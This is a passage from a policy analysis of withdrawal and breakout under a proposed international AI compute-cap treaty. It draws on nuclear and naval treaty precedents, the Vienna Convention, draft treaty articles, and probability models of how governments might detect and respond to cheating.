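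The second withdrawal was from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which had unlimited duration and required the same six months' notice, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Withdrawal from the INF Treaty*. The United States gave notice on 2 February 2019, after years of accusing Russia of a violation that Russia denied. Both countries suspended their participation that day, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019). The treaty lapsed on 2 August.

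The six months left time for diplomacy, and an American op-ed in The Moscow Times (2019) pointed out that the United States could revoke its notice if Russia returned to compliance. But the notice period restrained neither side, because both had suspended their obligations on its first day. A state that wanted to leave a compute cap could copy this by accusing a rival of cheating, suspending its own obligations and starting its training run at once.

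### The Vienna Convention

The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, signed in 1969, contains the general rules on ending treaties. The United States has never ratified it, but LegaCarta's database of trade treaties describes it as a codification of customary law, which also binds states that haven't joined.

If a treaty has an exit clause, a party may leave as the clause provides, or at any time if all the other parties consent. If the treaty has no such clause, a party can't withdraw on its own unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to do so. Even then, it must give at least 12 months' notice. A state that withdraws must leave the whole treaty unless the text allows otherwise, so it could not withdraw only from the inspections.

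The other parties have further options after a material breach, which means either repudiating the treaty without legal grounds or violating a provision essential to its purpose. A large forbidden training run would surely qualify. If the treaty has only two parties, the other state may terminate or suspend it. If there are more, the others may do either by unanimous agreement, and any one of them may suspend its own obligations if the breach radically changes every party's position. A state that keeps to a compute cap while another races will fall behind, so a single breach probably meets this condition and could let every other party suspend its obligations.

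A government that discovers a breach can also lose the right to invoke it by acting as if the treaty were still working normally. Intelligence agencies that want to watch a secret site for a year before saying anything should take legal advice first.

The convention's procedure is too slow to respond to a breakout. A state that invokes a breach must notify the other parties and, except in cases of special urgency, wait at least three months for objections. If another state objects and the parties can't settle the matter within a year, any of them may request conciliation. The conciliators have another year to report, and their conclusions aren't binding. A compute agreement would need its own, faster procedure.

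Changed circumstances are a narrower ground for withdrawal. The parties must not have foreseen the change, and it must affect an essential basis of their consent and radically transform what they still have to do. A state can't rely on a change that its own breach caused. Finke suggests that a likely case would be an outsider gaining a realistic chance of developing more advanced AI than the members. But if the agreement contains rules for dealing with outsiders, it will be hard to claim that the parties did not foresee this.

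Once an exit takes effect, the state no longer has to comply with the treaty, but it remains responsible for any breach it committed while it was a party. For example, a state that completed an illegal run in March and left in June would still be responsible for that run.

The cap also continues to bind the remaining parties to each other, because a lawful exit isn't a breach. If one of twenty parties leaves, its main rival must still comply with the cap as a duty to the other eighteen, and must give its own notice before it can lawfully exceed the cap. If the rival gives notice a month after the first party did, it will be bound for a month longer. Governments would therefore be tempted to give notice as soon as a rival did, unless the agreement provided another way to release them.

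### The exit and breach articles in AI drafts

Article XV of the MIRI draft starts with the familiar formula. The agreement has unlimited duration, but a party may withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests. It must give the agreement's Coalition Technical Body 12 months' notice. Unlike the NPT, the draft doesn't require the party to state its reasons.

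The article is much stricter about what happens during those 12 months. The leaving state must help the other parties certify that it will be unable to develop, train or deploy dangerous AI systems, including any above the agreement's thresholds. In particular, it must either hand over its advanced chip-making equipment and every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents, or make them permanently inoperable. Anything it hands over must leave its territory. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these duties go beyond those in the historical withdrawal clauses they found.

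MIRI's *Summary* (2026) calls the withdrawal article a process for "orderly withdrawal". A state must give up its chips before it can leave, so a state that wants to race has no reason to use the article. It is useful only to a state that wants to leave for another reason and is willing to do without large-scale AI hardware. A state that gave notice but kept its chips would be in breach.

Articles XI and XII deal with breaches. Under Article XI, any party may raise a concern about another, which must acknowledge it within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days. If that fails, the complaining party can go to the Executive Council, initially the United States and China, and request an inspection of the suspected site. If the council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the violator give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend what the draft calls Protective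 Actions. These inspections need the council's consensus, so either founding member could apparently block one on its own territory.

Article XII lets a party take Protective Actions if there is credible evidence that a state is violating the agreement to develop superintelligence, or is about to. These actions include cyberattacks, seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware. They must be necessary and proportionate, and except in emergencies they should come after milder measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council. The acting state must announce its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. The council reviews the action, but the article does not require its permission beforehand.

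Article XV keeps a state subject to these actions after it leaves. The legal basis is stronger for a former party than for a state that never joined, because the Vienna Convention lets a treaty specify which obligations survive an exit, and a former party accepted this one when it joined. A treaty can't impose obligations on an outsider without its consent. Force against an outsider would have to rest on the right of self-defence, which Article XII invokes, and governments may not agree that this right covers a strike on a training run. The drafters say they "are not well-versed in international law" in *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

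Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, proposes a more traditional exit. A party would give the UN Secretary-General six months' notice, with a statement of the extraordinary events behind its withdrawal, and could keep its chips. The proposed cap is 10²⁴ FLOP, as in the MIRI draft, but the exit terms are very different.

Finke recommends a notice period of four months, based on a scenario in which an outsider acquires enough chips for a run at the cap and starts building a data centre. The members need to be free to exceed the cap before the outsider catches up, and the fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build. This argument sets a maximum for the notice period, whereas a government that fears a breakout by another member wants a minimum. Four months is fairly short by historical standards, at the 28th percentile of 86 international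 agreements.

| Text | Notice | Must the state give reasons? | What happens to its chips or weapons? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPT | 3 months | Yes | No provision in the exit clause |
| ABM Treaty | 6 months | Yes | No provision in the exit clause |
| INF Treaty | 6 months | Yes | No provision in the exit clause |
| Miotti | 6 months | Yes | No provision in the exit clause |
| Scher and colleagues | 12 months | No | The state hands over or disables its large chip clusters |

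### Easy exits and hard exits

Exit terms affect both sneakout and breakout. If a state can leave after three months and keep its chips, it has less reason to pay for a secret programme and risk discovery. If leaving is slow or burdensome, secret cheating and open breach both become more attractive by comparison. Finke similarly argues that members are more likely to violate an agreement that leaves them too little sovereignty. The danger is greatest if members can't shut down each other's chips and the main penalty is a loss of reputation.

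This argument applies best to states that feel trapped. A state that cheats to get ahead of its rivals wants them to keep obeying the cap, and announcing its exit would alert them, so it may prefer secrecy however easy it is to leave. An easy exit also has a drawback for honest members. They know that any rival could be free of the cap within three months, and they may start preparing for that themselves.

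A fixed term would remove some of the pressure to leave the agreement. Finke recommends an initial period after which a new organization would set the conditions for relaxing the cap, with withdrawal reserved for extraordinary circumstances. A government that disliked the cap could then wait for the next decision. But with a simple expiry date, developers who expect the parties not to renew the agreement can spend the last months preparing to race.

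### A case with three months' notice

Suppose an agreement requires three months' (13 weeks') notice of withdrawal, and a state could complete a breakout in 26 weeks. As in the earlier example, the other governments need eight weeks to detect a race, confirm it and decide what to do. Without notice, they have 18 weeks left to act.

Suppose the state gives notice, respects the cap and lets inspections continue until the notice expires. The race then runs from week 13 to week 39. If the other governments start work on a response as soon as they receive the notice and agree on one within eight weeks, they have 31 weeks left. If they wait until the race starts, hoping the state will change its mind, and then take eight weeks to agree, they have 18 weeks left, the same as without notice.

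Finally, suppose the agreement lets the state send the inspectors home on the day it gives notice. The state secretly starts the forbidden run that evening and finishes in week 26. Governments that assume the run has begun and start their eight weeks immediately still have 18 weeks left. Those that trust the official date and wait until week 13 to start have only five.

| Case | Race ends | Response ready | Weeks left to act |
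|---|---|---|---|
| No notice | Week 26 | Week 8 | 18 |
| Inspected notice, governments prepare at once | Week 39 | Week 8 | 31 |
| Inspected notice, governments wait for the race | Week 39 | Week 21 | 18 |
| Uninspected notice, governments assume the worst | Week 26 | Week 8 | 18 |
| Uninspected notice, governments trust the date | Week 26 | Week 21 | 5 |

A notice period without inspections can therefore be worse than no notice period, because it gives other governments a false date to plan around. On the working figures used earlier, a state with 100,000 H100s could perform about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in those 13 weeks, about 30 times a cap of 10²⁵, while still officially a party.

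The best-case figure of 31 weeks is slightly optimistic, because the state could lawfully hire staff, test its software on small runs and install extra power during the notice period. If this shortened the breakout by six weeks, the others would have 25 weeks. Five of those would fall before the race began, when the state had done nothing illegal and force would be very hard to justify.

Inspectors should count the chips again just before they leave, so that outside estimates of the finishing date start from a recent figure.

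### Ways to restrict exit or raise its price

Longer notice is the simplest change. Each extra week gives other governments another week to respond, if inspections continue and they use the time. But a state that faces a year's delay has more reason to break the cap openly, or to suspend its obligations on the first day as the United States and Russia did in 2019. The agreement could require inspections to continue during any suspension, so other governments could at least see what the state was doing. Long notice also holds back law-abiding members if an outsider is catching up. They could solve this by raising the cap together, provided they can agree quickly enough.

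Some duties could continue after a state leaves the agreement. For example, a former party might have to accept inspections for two more years. Even if a state determined to race expelled the inspectors, other governments could treat the expulsion as a breach. Scher and colleagues point to a partial precedent in North Korea, which the Security Council sanctioned after its 2006 nuclear test even though it had already withdrawn from the NPT. Those sanctions did not end its weapons programme. States may also refuse to join an agreement that would still bind them after they leave.

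A duty to return or disable chips acts more directly, since a state without chips can't race. But the leaving state would have to carry it out after deciding to stop cooperating. The duty is also a severe demand, because the same chips run the country's ordinary AI services. Returning chips might be a reasonable condition if a country received them as a benefit of membership, but a country that makes its own has nobody to return them to.

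Scher and colleagues describe three ways to reduce the need for cooperation, none of which their draft adopts. The United States and China could install kill switches in each other's clusters. Chips could carry locks that need regular approval from several countries, which would withhold it if the owner left the agreement. Or the parties could put important data centres in third countries, where others could seize or destroy them. Any of these would give foreign governments power over a country's AI services, and they might use that power in an unrelated dispute. A state could also spend years secretly learning how to remove the locks before giving notice of withdrawal.

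Liability for earlier breaches would make it harder for a state to escape the penalty for secret cheating by withdrawing. The Vienna Convention already preserves responsibility for past acts, but an agreement could specify what a violator owes, such as compensation and deletion of the illegal model. Both are hard to enforce, because nobody can be sure that a state has deleted every copy, and a government that expects a decisive advantage from its model won't worry much about compensation. Evidence may also disappear after the inspectors leave, so they should keep copies of job registers and camera footage abroad.

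An agreement could forbid a party from leaving while it is under investigation. This would prevent a state from giving notice as soon as inspectors asked about a suspicious building. But without a time limit, a rival could keep a state in the agreement indefinitely by making one accusation after another. A 60-day limit would prevent this and still allow time for an inspection. A guilty state might still openly breach the agreement rather than wait for the result.

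The mildest option is an automatic meeting of the other parties whenever one gives notice. If they met within two weeks, they would be more likely to prepare their response during the notice period, which made a difference of 13 weeks in the case above. The leaving state could explain its grievance and, if the others addressed it, revoke its notice before it took effect. But a state might give notice just to obtain concessions. Also, if the Executive Council conducted the review under the MIRI draft, the United States or China would review its own withdrawal if it were the one leaving.

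## Covert preparation followed by open exit

A state that wants to exceed a compute cap can work in secret while the project is small enough to hide, then openly leave the agreement once it needs its large declared data centres to finish. During the secret stage, its rivals go on obeying the cap. When it leaves, they learn that a race has begun, but not how much of the work the state has already done.

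North Korea, Germany between the wars and Japan in the 1930s all combined secret preparation with an open exit. There is no proof that any of them followed a single plan from start to finish, and secrecy helped them to very different degrees.

### North Korea, 1993–2003

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, but inspections began only in 1992. By then, the country had a small reactor at Yongbyon and a plant that could separate plutonium from the reactor's spent fuel. It showed inspectors about 62 grams of plutonium. The chronology below comes mainly from the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards*.

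| Date | What North Korea did | What others knew |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 to early 1993 | Declared its plutonium, then refused access to two suspected waste sites | Inspectors' analysis pointed to undeclared plutonium, but not to a definite amount |
| 12 March 1993 | Gave notice that it was leaving the treaty | The notice was public |
| June 1993 | Suspended the notice a day before it took effect | Inspectors still had only limited access |
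| May 1994 | Hurriedly removed the reactor's fuel | Inspectors could no longer reconstruct the reactor's history |
| October 1994 | Agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium facilities | Inspectors stayed at Yongbyon to monitor the freeze |
| October 2002 | Acknowledged a uranium enrichment programme, according to the United States, but later denied having done so | American agencies didn't know where the programme was |
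| 22–27 December 2002 | Cut the seals, disabled the cameras and ordered the inspectors out | Inspectors saw this happen |
| 10–11 January 2003 | Left the treaty on one day's notice | The announcement was public |

*The Right to Withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)* (Bunn and Timerbaev, 2005) explains that North Korea suspended its first withdrawal notice in 1993 after 89 days and later counted those days towards the required three months, which left one day to serve. Its later announcement, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *Text of North Korea's Statement on NPT Withdrawal*, therefore declared an "automatic and immediate effectuation" of the withdrawal. A compute agreement could prevent this trick by stating that a suspended notice lapses and that a new notice restarts the full period.

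North Korean officials later said that they had begun reprocessing 8,000 spent fuel rods in mid-January 2003 and finished by the end of June. Hecker (2004), in *Visit to the Yongbyon Nuclear Scientific Research Center in North Korea*, told the US Senate that the rods were no longer in their storage pool, but that he could not confirm when the reprocessing plant had operated. The rods held perhaps 25 to 30 kilograms of plutonium, enough for four to six weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *North Korea's Nuclear Weapons* (2007). Satellite images showed trucks at Yongbyon in late January 2003, but not whether they were carrying fuel to the plant.

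The secret uranium programme probably did little to shorten this open phase. In 2002 the CIA estimated that the enrichment plant might be fully operational by mid-decade at the earliest, and environmental evidence suggests that the device North Korea tested in October 2006 used plutonium. The fuel rods mattered much more, and they were not secret, since inspectors had monitored them for eight years. The reactor's output is usually estimated at 6 kilograms of plutonium a year, so it would have needed four or five years to produce the amount in the rods.

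Earlier secret work may have helped more. Hecker inferred from his hosts' remarks about their equipment that North Korea had made plutonium metal before inspections began in 1992. By 1994, Western intelligence agencies believed it had separated enough plutonium for one or two bombs, and in December 2002 Secretary of State Colin Powell said it had possessed "a couple of nuclear weapons" for years. If Powell was right, North Korea had acquired its first weapons in secret, and the open phase only enlarged its arsenal.

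### German rearmament, 1919–1935

Germany is a better example of secret work leading to an open exit. The 1919 Treaty of Versailles banned it from having an air force or submarines and strictly limited the rest of its armed forces. *Long-Term Deception* (Gordon, 2018) describes how successive governments evaded the ban on military aviation. Under a secret 1922 agreement, German pilots trained and tested aircraft at Lipetsk in the Soviet Union, where Allied inspectors could not go. Officers formally left the army while they trained there. The defence ministry inflated its budget requests for parts and labour and spent the surplus on the secret programme.

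Much of the preparation was legal. Germany openly ran a commercial flying school, and in 1926 the Allies agreed to let Germany build fast aircraft for air shows and speed records. German engineers used those designs as the basis for the aircraft they tested at Lipetsk and elsewhere.

The Allies withdrew their inspectors in January 1927. The inspectors concluded in their final report that Germany had never intended to disarm, but the report had little effect in London or Paris. Germany then built airfields in areas that foreign military attachés rarely visited.

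Germany openly abandoned the military restrictions of the Treaty of Versailles in the spring of 1935. Hermann Göring announced on 10 March that the country had an air force, and the government reintroduced conscription on 16 March. Hitler renounced the treaty's arms clauses on 21 May. According to *German preparation for aggression*, which draws on documents from the Nuremberg trials, the rearmament programme had by then grown too large to hide and was due to expand further.

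*The fight of the Navy against Versailles 1919* (Schuessler, 1937), the German navy's secret official history, supports this. It calls 1933 to 1935 a period of "concealed rearmament". According to the history, when Hitler declared Germany free of the restrictions, he relied on the strength built up during those years, and the declaration removed the navy's last constraint, the need for camouflage.

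Submarines provide the clearest evidence that secrecy shortened the open phase. Germany had preserved its ability to design and build them through work in the Netherlands, Turkey, Finland and Spain, according to *Kriegsmarine Part I*. In 1932, the navy also set up a submarine school disguised as a school for anti-submarine warfare. It commissioned its first new submarine, U-1, on 29 June 1935, less than six weeks after Hitler renounced the arms clauses. The shipyard had started building it that February.

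The air force gained less. Years of secret work had produced pilots, designs and airfields, but the air ministry apparently was not ready for the announcement. It painted transport aircraft to look like new bombers and flew them in displays alongside fighters that had no suitable weapons yet. British and French officials had probably expected an announcement, but they did not know how strong the force was. Gordon finds that the British went from underestimating its strength to overestimating it within months.

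Germany also kept secrets after its exit. In 1936, its published budget showed about 340 million Reichsmarks in spending, while a secret budget exceeded 3 billion. A state that leaves a compute cap could likewise hide its progress so that rivals delay, or exaggerate it so that they give up.

It is less clear how much the shorter open phase mattered. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that other governments knew about the violations but lacked the political will to enforce the treaty. If so, an earlier warning might have changed little.

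### Japan's naval exit, 1934–1936

Japan's exit was the most orderly of the three. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 capped Japan's battleship fleet at three-fifths the size of the British or American one and limited new battleships to 35,000 tons. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 limited smaller warships. On 29 December 1934, Japan gave the two years' notice that the Washington treaty required. It walked out of talks on a replacement in January 1936, and the limits ended on 31 December 1936.

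Other governments therefore knew the date two years in advance, but they didn't know what Japan was planning to build. In October 1934, the naval staff had asked designers for a battleship far above the limit. The navy laid down the resulting ship, the *Yamato*, in November 1937 and commissioned it in December 1941. Workers screened the shipyard from view, and American intelligence underestimated the ship's guns for most of the war.

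The treaties limited construction, not design, so this part of the preparation was secret but lawful. Japan also built naval tenders that shipyards could later convert into aircraft carriers. Meanwhile, it broke the rules on a smaller scale by building some cruisers heavier than it declared.

Secret design work shortened the open phase by at most 26 months, the time between the request and the end of the limits. But the long notice period also gave Japan's rivals time to start building, even though they had underestimated what Japan was planning. Britain laid down a new battleship on 1 January 1937, the first day after the limits ended, and the United States laid down one eight days before the *Yamato*. Both ships were much smaller than the *Yamato*, but they entered service before it.

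### How much warning secret work removes

Let T be the time that an openly racing state would need to complete the whole breakout. If it has already done a fraction f of the work in secret, the open phase takes:

(1 − f) × T

The other governments' total delay before they can respond, D, stays the same. Their warning time becomes:

(1 − f) × T − D

In the earlier example, T was six months and D about two, which left the other governments four months to act. If the state secretly does half the work beforehand, the open phase lasts only three months, and the time to act falls by three-quarters, to one month. If it does two-thirds of the work in secret (f = 2/3), the open phase ends just as the other governments are ready to respond, so they have no time to act.

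The formula counts only work that would otherwise delay the open phase. A spare power station saves no time if the state is short of chips. Many steps can also happen in parallel, so finishing one early may make no difference.

Other governments won't know f, which makes planning difficult. If they assume it is zero, they may think they have months for sanctions to work when the race is nearly over. If they assume the worst, they will feel pressure to respond immediately to every withdrawal, even one by a state that has prepared nothing.

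### What a state could prepare for an AI breakout

Hidden chips can do part of the training run before the state leaves. Suppose the run would take 100,000 declared H100-equivalents six months, or 600,000 chip-months. A hidden cluster of 10,000 could do a fifth of that, 120,000 chip-months, in a year. Engineers would then copy the partly trained model to the declared data centres and finish the run there, which would cut the open phase from 6 months to 4.8.

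This transfer would be far easier to conceal than moving a truckload of fuel rods. The engineers need to move only a checkpoint, the files that store the model's parameters and the other values needed to resume training. However, work on a small cluster may not carry over fully to a large one. The developers might have to change the training settings, or might find it better to start again with a larger model.

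Better algorithms can shorten the open run without any hidden training. If a secret method halves the computation needed for the same capability, the open phase is half as long, as if f were 1/2. At the estimated rate cited earlier, the computation needed falls to a third each year, so a research team a year ahead of everyone else would cut a six-month run to two months. This applies only to a private lead, because other governments can include published advances in their own estimates of T.

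A state could also prepare data by collecting and cleaning text, writing practice problems for reinforcement learning and building the software that grades the answers. None of this needs a large cluster, although the staff would want some computing power to test the material. Preparing the data early saves time only if developers would otherwise have to wait for it.

Much of the remaining preparation would be legal under a simple compute cap. Besides adding power and staff, the state could train a model up to the cap and continue from there after leaving. The six-month run in the example would use about 6.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Training up to the cap beforehand would complete less than 2 per cent of that if the cap were 10²⁵ FLOP, and about 16 per cent if it were 10²⁶. A low cap therefore preserves warning time as well as limiting what developers may do openly.

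### Why separate checks can miss the plan

Each of these preparations may look tolerable on its own. The next table combines the hidden cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents with a secret algorithm that halves the computation needed, and assumes that the cluster uses the algorithm for the whole year it runs.

| Secret preparation | Open phase in months | Warning time in months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.0 | 4.0 |
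| Hidden cluster only | 4.8 | 2.8 |
| Better algorithm only | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Both | 1.8 | None |

The hidden cluster saves 1.2 months with or without the new algorithm. But once the algorithm has cut the run to three months, less than 1.2 months of warning remains, and the cluster removes all of it. An official who assessed each preparation separately would wrongly conclude that other governments still had time to respond.

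Monitoring schemes tend to divide the work this way. Koopmanschap and Barten, for example, give each of their three monitoring tasks its own test of success. The search for hidden chips succeeds if no undeclared facility exceeds the compute threshold. This test makes sense for preventing a sneakout, but it doesn't rule out a smaller hidden site, which could still do part of a later open run.

Secret research receives even less attention. Only two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include monitoring where AI researchers work. If well-known researchers suddenly moved to an obscure institute, that would be one of the few outward signs of a secret algorithm project.

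The hidden share of the computing might not require a new building. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate of about 500 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, many of which could host part of a distributed cluster. Scher and colleagues note that operators often keep AI chips in the same buildings as ordinary ones. Inspectors may therefore need to look inside sites they already know about. Baker and colleagues suggest checking that builders have not included hidden rooms.

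The German case shows why old evidence matters. Gordon complains that people often treat a long deception as "a series of discrete events". A British analyst in 1938 who looked back only to Hitler's appointment in 1933 would have missed the pilots, designs and budget tricks his government inherited from earlier ones. Under a compute cap, a shipment of chips that disappeared five years ago may become relevant when the state that bought them starts enlarging a declared data centre.

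One remedy is for a single team to keep a running estimate of each state's remaining breakout time. The estimate would account for lawful preparations and plausible hidden work, and the team would shorten it when chips went missing or a research group fell silent. The team would also consider such signs together. Suppose it initially sees a 5 per cent chance that a state is preparing to leave and race, then observes four independent signs, each twice as likely if the state is preparing to do so than if it is not. Any one sign raises the chance to about 10 per cent, but all four raise it to about 46 per cent.

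Hiring researchers, building power stations and buying chips often won't be independent signs of preparation, because an ordinary boom in the AI industry could lead a state to do all three at once. A team that treated them as independent would mistake economic growth for a plan to break the cap. The estimate is most useful for deciding where to inspect next and how quickly a response would have to be ready.

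### Why the plan might fail

A long secret phase gives others more chances to discover it. If the risk of exposure is 3 per cent a month, a state has a 31 per cent chance of being found out within a year and a 52 per cent chance within two. The secret work that most shortens the open phase may also be the most likely to be exposed, because it requires more chips and more people.

Exposure can also force a state to leave before its covert preparation is finished. The confrontation over North Korea's uranium program came when, by the CIA's estimate, the enrichment plant was still years from full operation. A few months later, North Korea had left the treaty and was relying on its declared plutonium. A state that leaves a compute cap after such a discovery will have done less preparation than it planned, so its rivals will have more warning than if they had noticed nothing. But they will still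 face a race that they might have avoided by handling the evidence differently.

Giving notice also invites scrutiny of what the state has already done. Foreign intelligence agencies will watch it more closely, inspectors will want a final count of its chips, and employees who kept quiet about a small violation may speak up when they realize what it was for. Since leaving doesn't cancel liability for earlier breaches, the state has a reason to refuse inspections during the notice period, as North Korea did in 1993, or to skip the notice. Either choice would warn other parties that it might have something to hide, but it may accept the suspicion if only a few weeks of work remain.

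The strongest reason for doubt is that a small hidden cluster adds little to a large declared fleet. In the earlier example, 1,000 hidden H100-equivalents running for a year would do 2 per cent of the work and save less than four days. To do half the work in a year, the state would need 25,000. On the power figures used earlier, a single site that size would draw about 25 megawatts, well above the level at which satellite images become useful. The state could use several smaller sites or take longer, but either would create more chances of discovery.

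This objection is much weaker against secret algorithms. A better method makes every declared chip more productive, so its value grows with the size of the fleet. A few dozen people might be able to develop one, but they would still need enough computing power to test it, and methods that work in small experiments sometimes work less well in large runs. The state might learn only after leaving that its new method doesn't shorten the six-month race.

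## Ambiguous evidence of cheating and the politics of response

In January 1961, while governments were arguing about how to detect secret nuclear tests, the American strategist Fred Iklé published "After Detection—What?" in Foreign Affairs. Iklé, who later ran the US arms-control agency, argued that the risk of detection won't deter a state that expects to escape the penalty. Other governments therefore need to know how they will respond to a violation as well as how they will detect it.

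### Why detection alone doesn't deter

Iklé's RAND study *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960) examined four possible consequences of a detected violation. World opinion might turn against the violator. The injured country might respond politically. It might also take military measures to restore the situation that would have existed without the agreement, or go further than that.

Iklé expected little from world opinion, because people forget quickly. He thought sanctions would affect cautious violators more than adventurous ones, and that the injured government might value other policies more than punishing a past violation. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, quotes his summary of the cheater's view of purely restorative measures, "heads you lose, tails we're even". The cheater gains if nobody responds and is no worse off if somebody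 does. Iklé concluded that governments had to show they would make a "double sacrifice" by paying more for defence and accepting the risks of a more intense arms race.

A little algebra makes the same point. Let d be the chance that others detect a violation, r the chance that they respond once they have detected it, G the violator's gain if nobody responds, and L its loss if somebody does. The expected value of cheating is:

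(1 − d × r) × G − d × r × L

If the response only restores the old balance, L is zero and the violator can expect to gain from cheating unless detection and response are both certain. Suppose d is 80 per cent and r is 25 per cent. The violator then has a 20 per cent chance of facing a response, so L must be more than four times G to deter it. Better sensors that raise d to 95 per cent would reduce this to about 3.2 times, while keeping d at 80 per cent and doubling r to 50 per cent would reduce it to 1.5 times.

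Even restoring the old balance is difficult under a compute cap. The other parties can start their own large training runs, but the violator may already have finished and copied its model. Harsher responses include cutting off chip supplies and sabotaging the violator's project, as in the MAIM (Mutual Assured AI Malfunction) proposal.

Roberts found in 2001 that governments had many more tools than in 1961, including specialized inspection bodies, better-targeted sanctions and a more active Security Council. But he found few cases in which these tools had restored compliance without regime change.

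### How far evidence should move a government

Suppose a government thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that a rival is cheating on a compute cap. Its analysts then find that a shipment of chips has gone missing. They would expect to find a missing shipment in 60 per cent of cases in which the rival was cheating and 10 per cent of cases in which it was honest.

In 1,000 situations like this, the rival would be cheating in 50, and chips would go missing in 30 of those. It would be honest in the other 950, and chips would go missing in 95 of those. So after the discovery, the chance of cheating is 30 in 125, or 24 per cent. A second, independent signal of the same strength, such as unexplained heat from an old factory, would appear alongside the first in 18 of the cheating cases and about 9.5 of the honest ones. Seeing both would raise the probability of cheating to about 65 per cent, and a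 third such signal would raise it to about 92 per cent.

Whether a government should act on these figures depends on the harm a wrong decision would do. *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence* (O'Neill, 1991) applies a standard decision rule to accusations, and the same rule works for other responses. If B is the benefit of responding to a rival that is cheating and C is the harm of responding to one that is honest, a government should respond when the probability of cheating exceeds C ÷ (B + C). The ratios in the table are invented, but their order is realistic.

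| Response | Benefit if the rival is cheating : cost if it is honest | Lowest probability that justifies it |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for an explanation | 9 : 1 | 10% |
| Demand an inspection | 4 : 1 | 20% |
| Suspend chip sales | 1 : 1 | 50% |
| Attack a data centre | 1 : 9 | 90% |

At a 5 per cent probability of cheating, the government would continue routine monitoring. At 24 per cent, it could justify asking questions and demanding an inspection. At 65 per cent, it could suspend chip sales, but an attack would carry a one in three chance of hitting a state that had not cheated.

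The thresholds would fall if the government believed that a successful violation would give its rival a permanent and decisive lead. If the benefit of attacking a cheater were nine times the harm of attacking an honest state, a 10 per cent probability of cheating would be enough to justify an attack. Weak evidence is therefore much more likely to lead to an attack when a government believes that AI will soon be decisive.

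The second signal adds much less if the two signals aren't independent. Suppose that, once chips have gone missing, the heat appears in 80 per cent of cheating cases and 50 per cent of honest ones. The probability of cheating then rises from 24 per cent to only about 34 per cent.

Officials can also disagree honestly because they started from different beliefs. An official who initially put the chance of cheating at 1 per cent would raise it to 27 per cent after two independent signals, while one who started at 20 per cent would reach 90 per cent. O'Neill points out that neither is irrational if their initial beliefs reflect real experience of the other side.

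He also shows that a better verification system can leave a government less certain that a warning means cheating. In his example, a poor detector flags 30 per cent of violations and 20 per cent of honest behaviour, while an improved one flags 76 per cent and 10 per cent. The inspected state knows about the improvement, so in his model its chance of cheating falls from 53 to 12 per cent. The chance that the state is cheating when the detector gives a warning also falls, from 63 to 50 per cent, because cheating is much rarer. Governments that judged the detectors by how sure they felt after a warning would therefore prefer the old one, even though the new one leads to far less cheating.

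### Earlier compliance disputes

The United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on how much uncertainty to accept in a complete ban on nuclear tests. Seismologists couldn't always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the two sides discussed inspecting suspicious sites. In early 1963, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an article in the online journal War on the Rocks, describes both numbers as political judgments rather than technical findings. The two sides also disagreed on other points, and the treaty signed that year left underground tests legal.

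In 1983, American satellites spotted a large radar under construction at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border. The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country and facing outward, because an inland one could help to run a nationwide missile defence. Soviet officials said the radar was for tracking objects in space. O'Neill notes that both the Reagan administration and the Arms Control Association, which supported the treaty, considered it a violation. The United States stayed in the treaty but said it would not conclude a new strategic arms agreement until the Soviet Union corrected the problem. In 1989, the Soviet government agreed to dismantle the radar and admitted the breach.

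The evidence about Russia's 9M729 cruise missile was harder to show to the public. The INF Treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. According to American intelligence, Russia tested the missile beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher and at shorter ranges from a mobile one. The treaty allowed long-range tests from fixed launchers if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft, so analysts had to combine the two sets of tests to infer a violation. Russia said the missile's range was below 500 kilometres.

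In July 2014, the United States formally accused Russia of violating the treaty. James Acton, writing in the National Interest (2014), opposed a hasty American exit and wanted NATO to improve its ability to detect and track cruise missiles in Eastern Europe, to deny Russia some of the benefit of its violation. The United States stayed in for several more years, but diplomacy and sanctions failed, and the treaty ended in August 2019 with the Russian missiles still deployed. In February 2026, more than eleven years after the accusation, a senior American official said that the restorative response, US missiles in the same range, was close to deployment.

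Iraq was a false alarm with far worse consequences. It had run secret weapons programmes before 1991 and obstructed inspectors afterwards, so most governments had good reason to suspect it. UN inspectors returned in November 2002 after a four-year absence. On 5 February 2003, Secretary of State Colin Powell presented American intelligence on Iraq's alleged weapons to the Security Council. On 7 March, the head of the IAEA reported no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. The United States and its allies invaded less than two weeks later. In 2004, American investigators concluded that Iraq had held no significant stocks of banned weapons.

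Some of the evidence against Iraq was much less independent than it seemed. A presidential commission later found that nearly all the intelligence on mobile biological laboratories came from one informant, who had made it up. Analysts had also underestimated how often an innocent state might behave suspiciously. Iraq had reasons for secrecy other than hiding weapons, including wanting Iran to believe it might still have some. A state that turns inspectors away from a data centre may similarly be hiding a military secret rather than a forbidden training run.

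### The disputed test at Lop Nur

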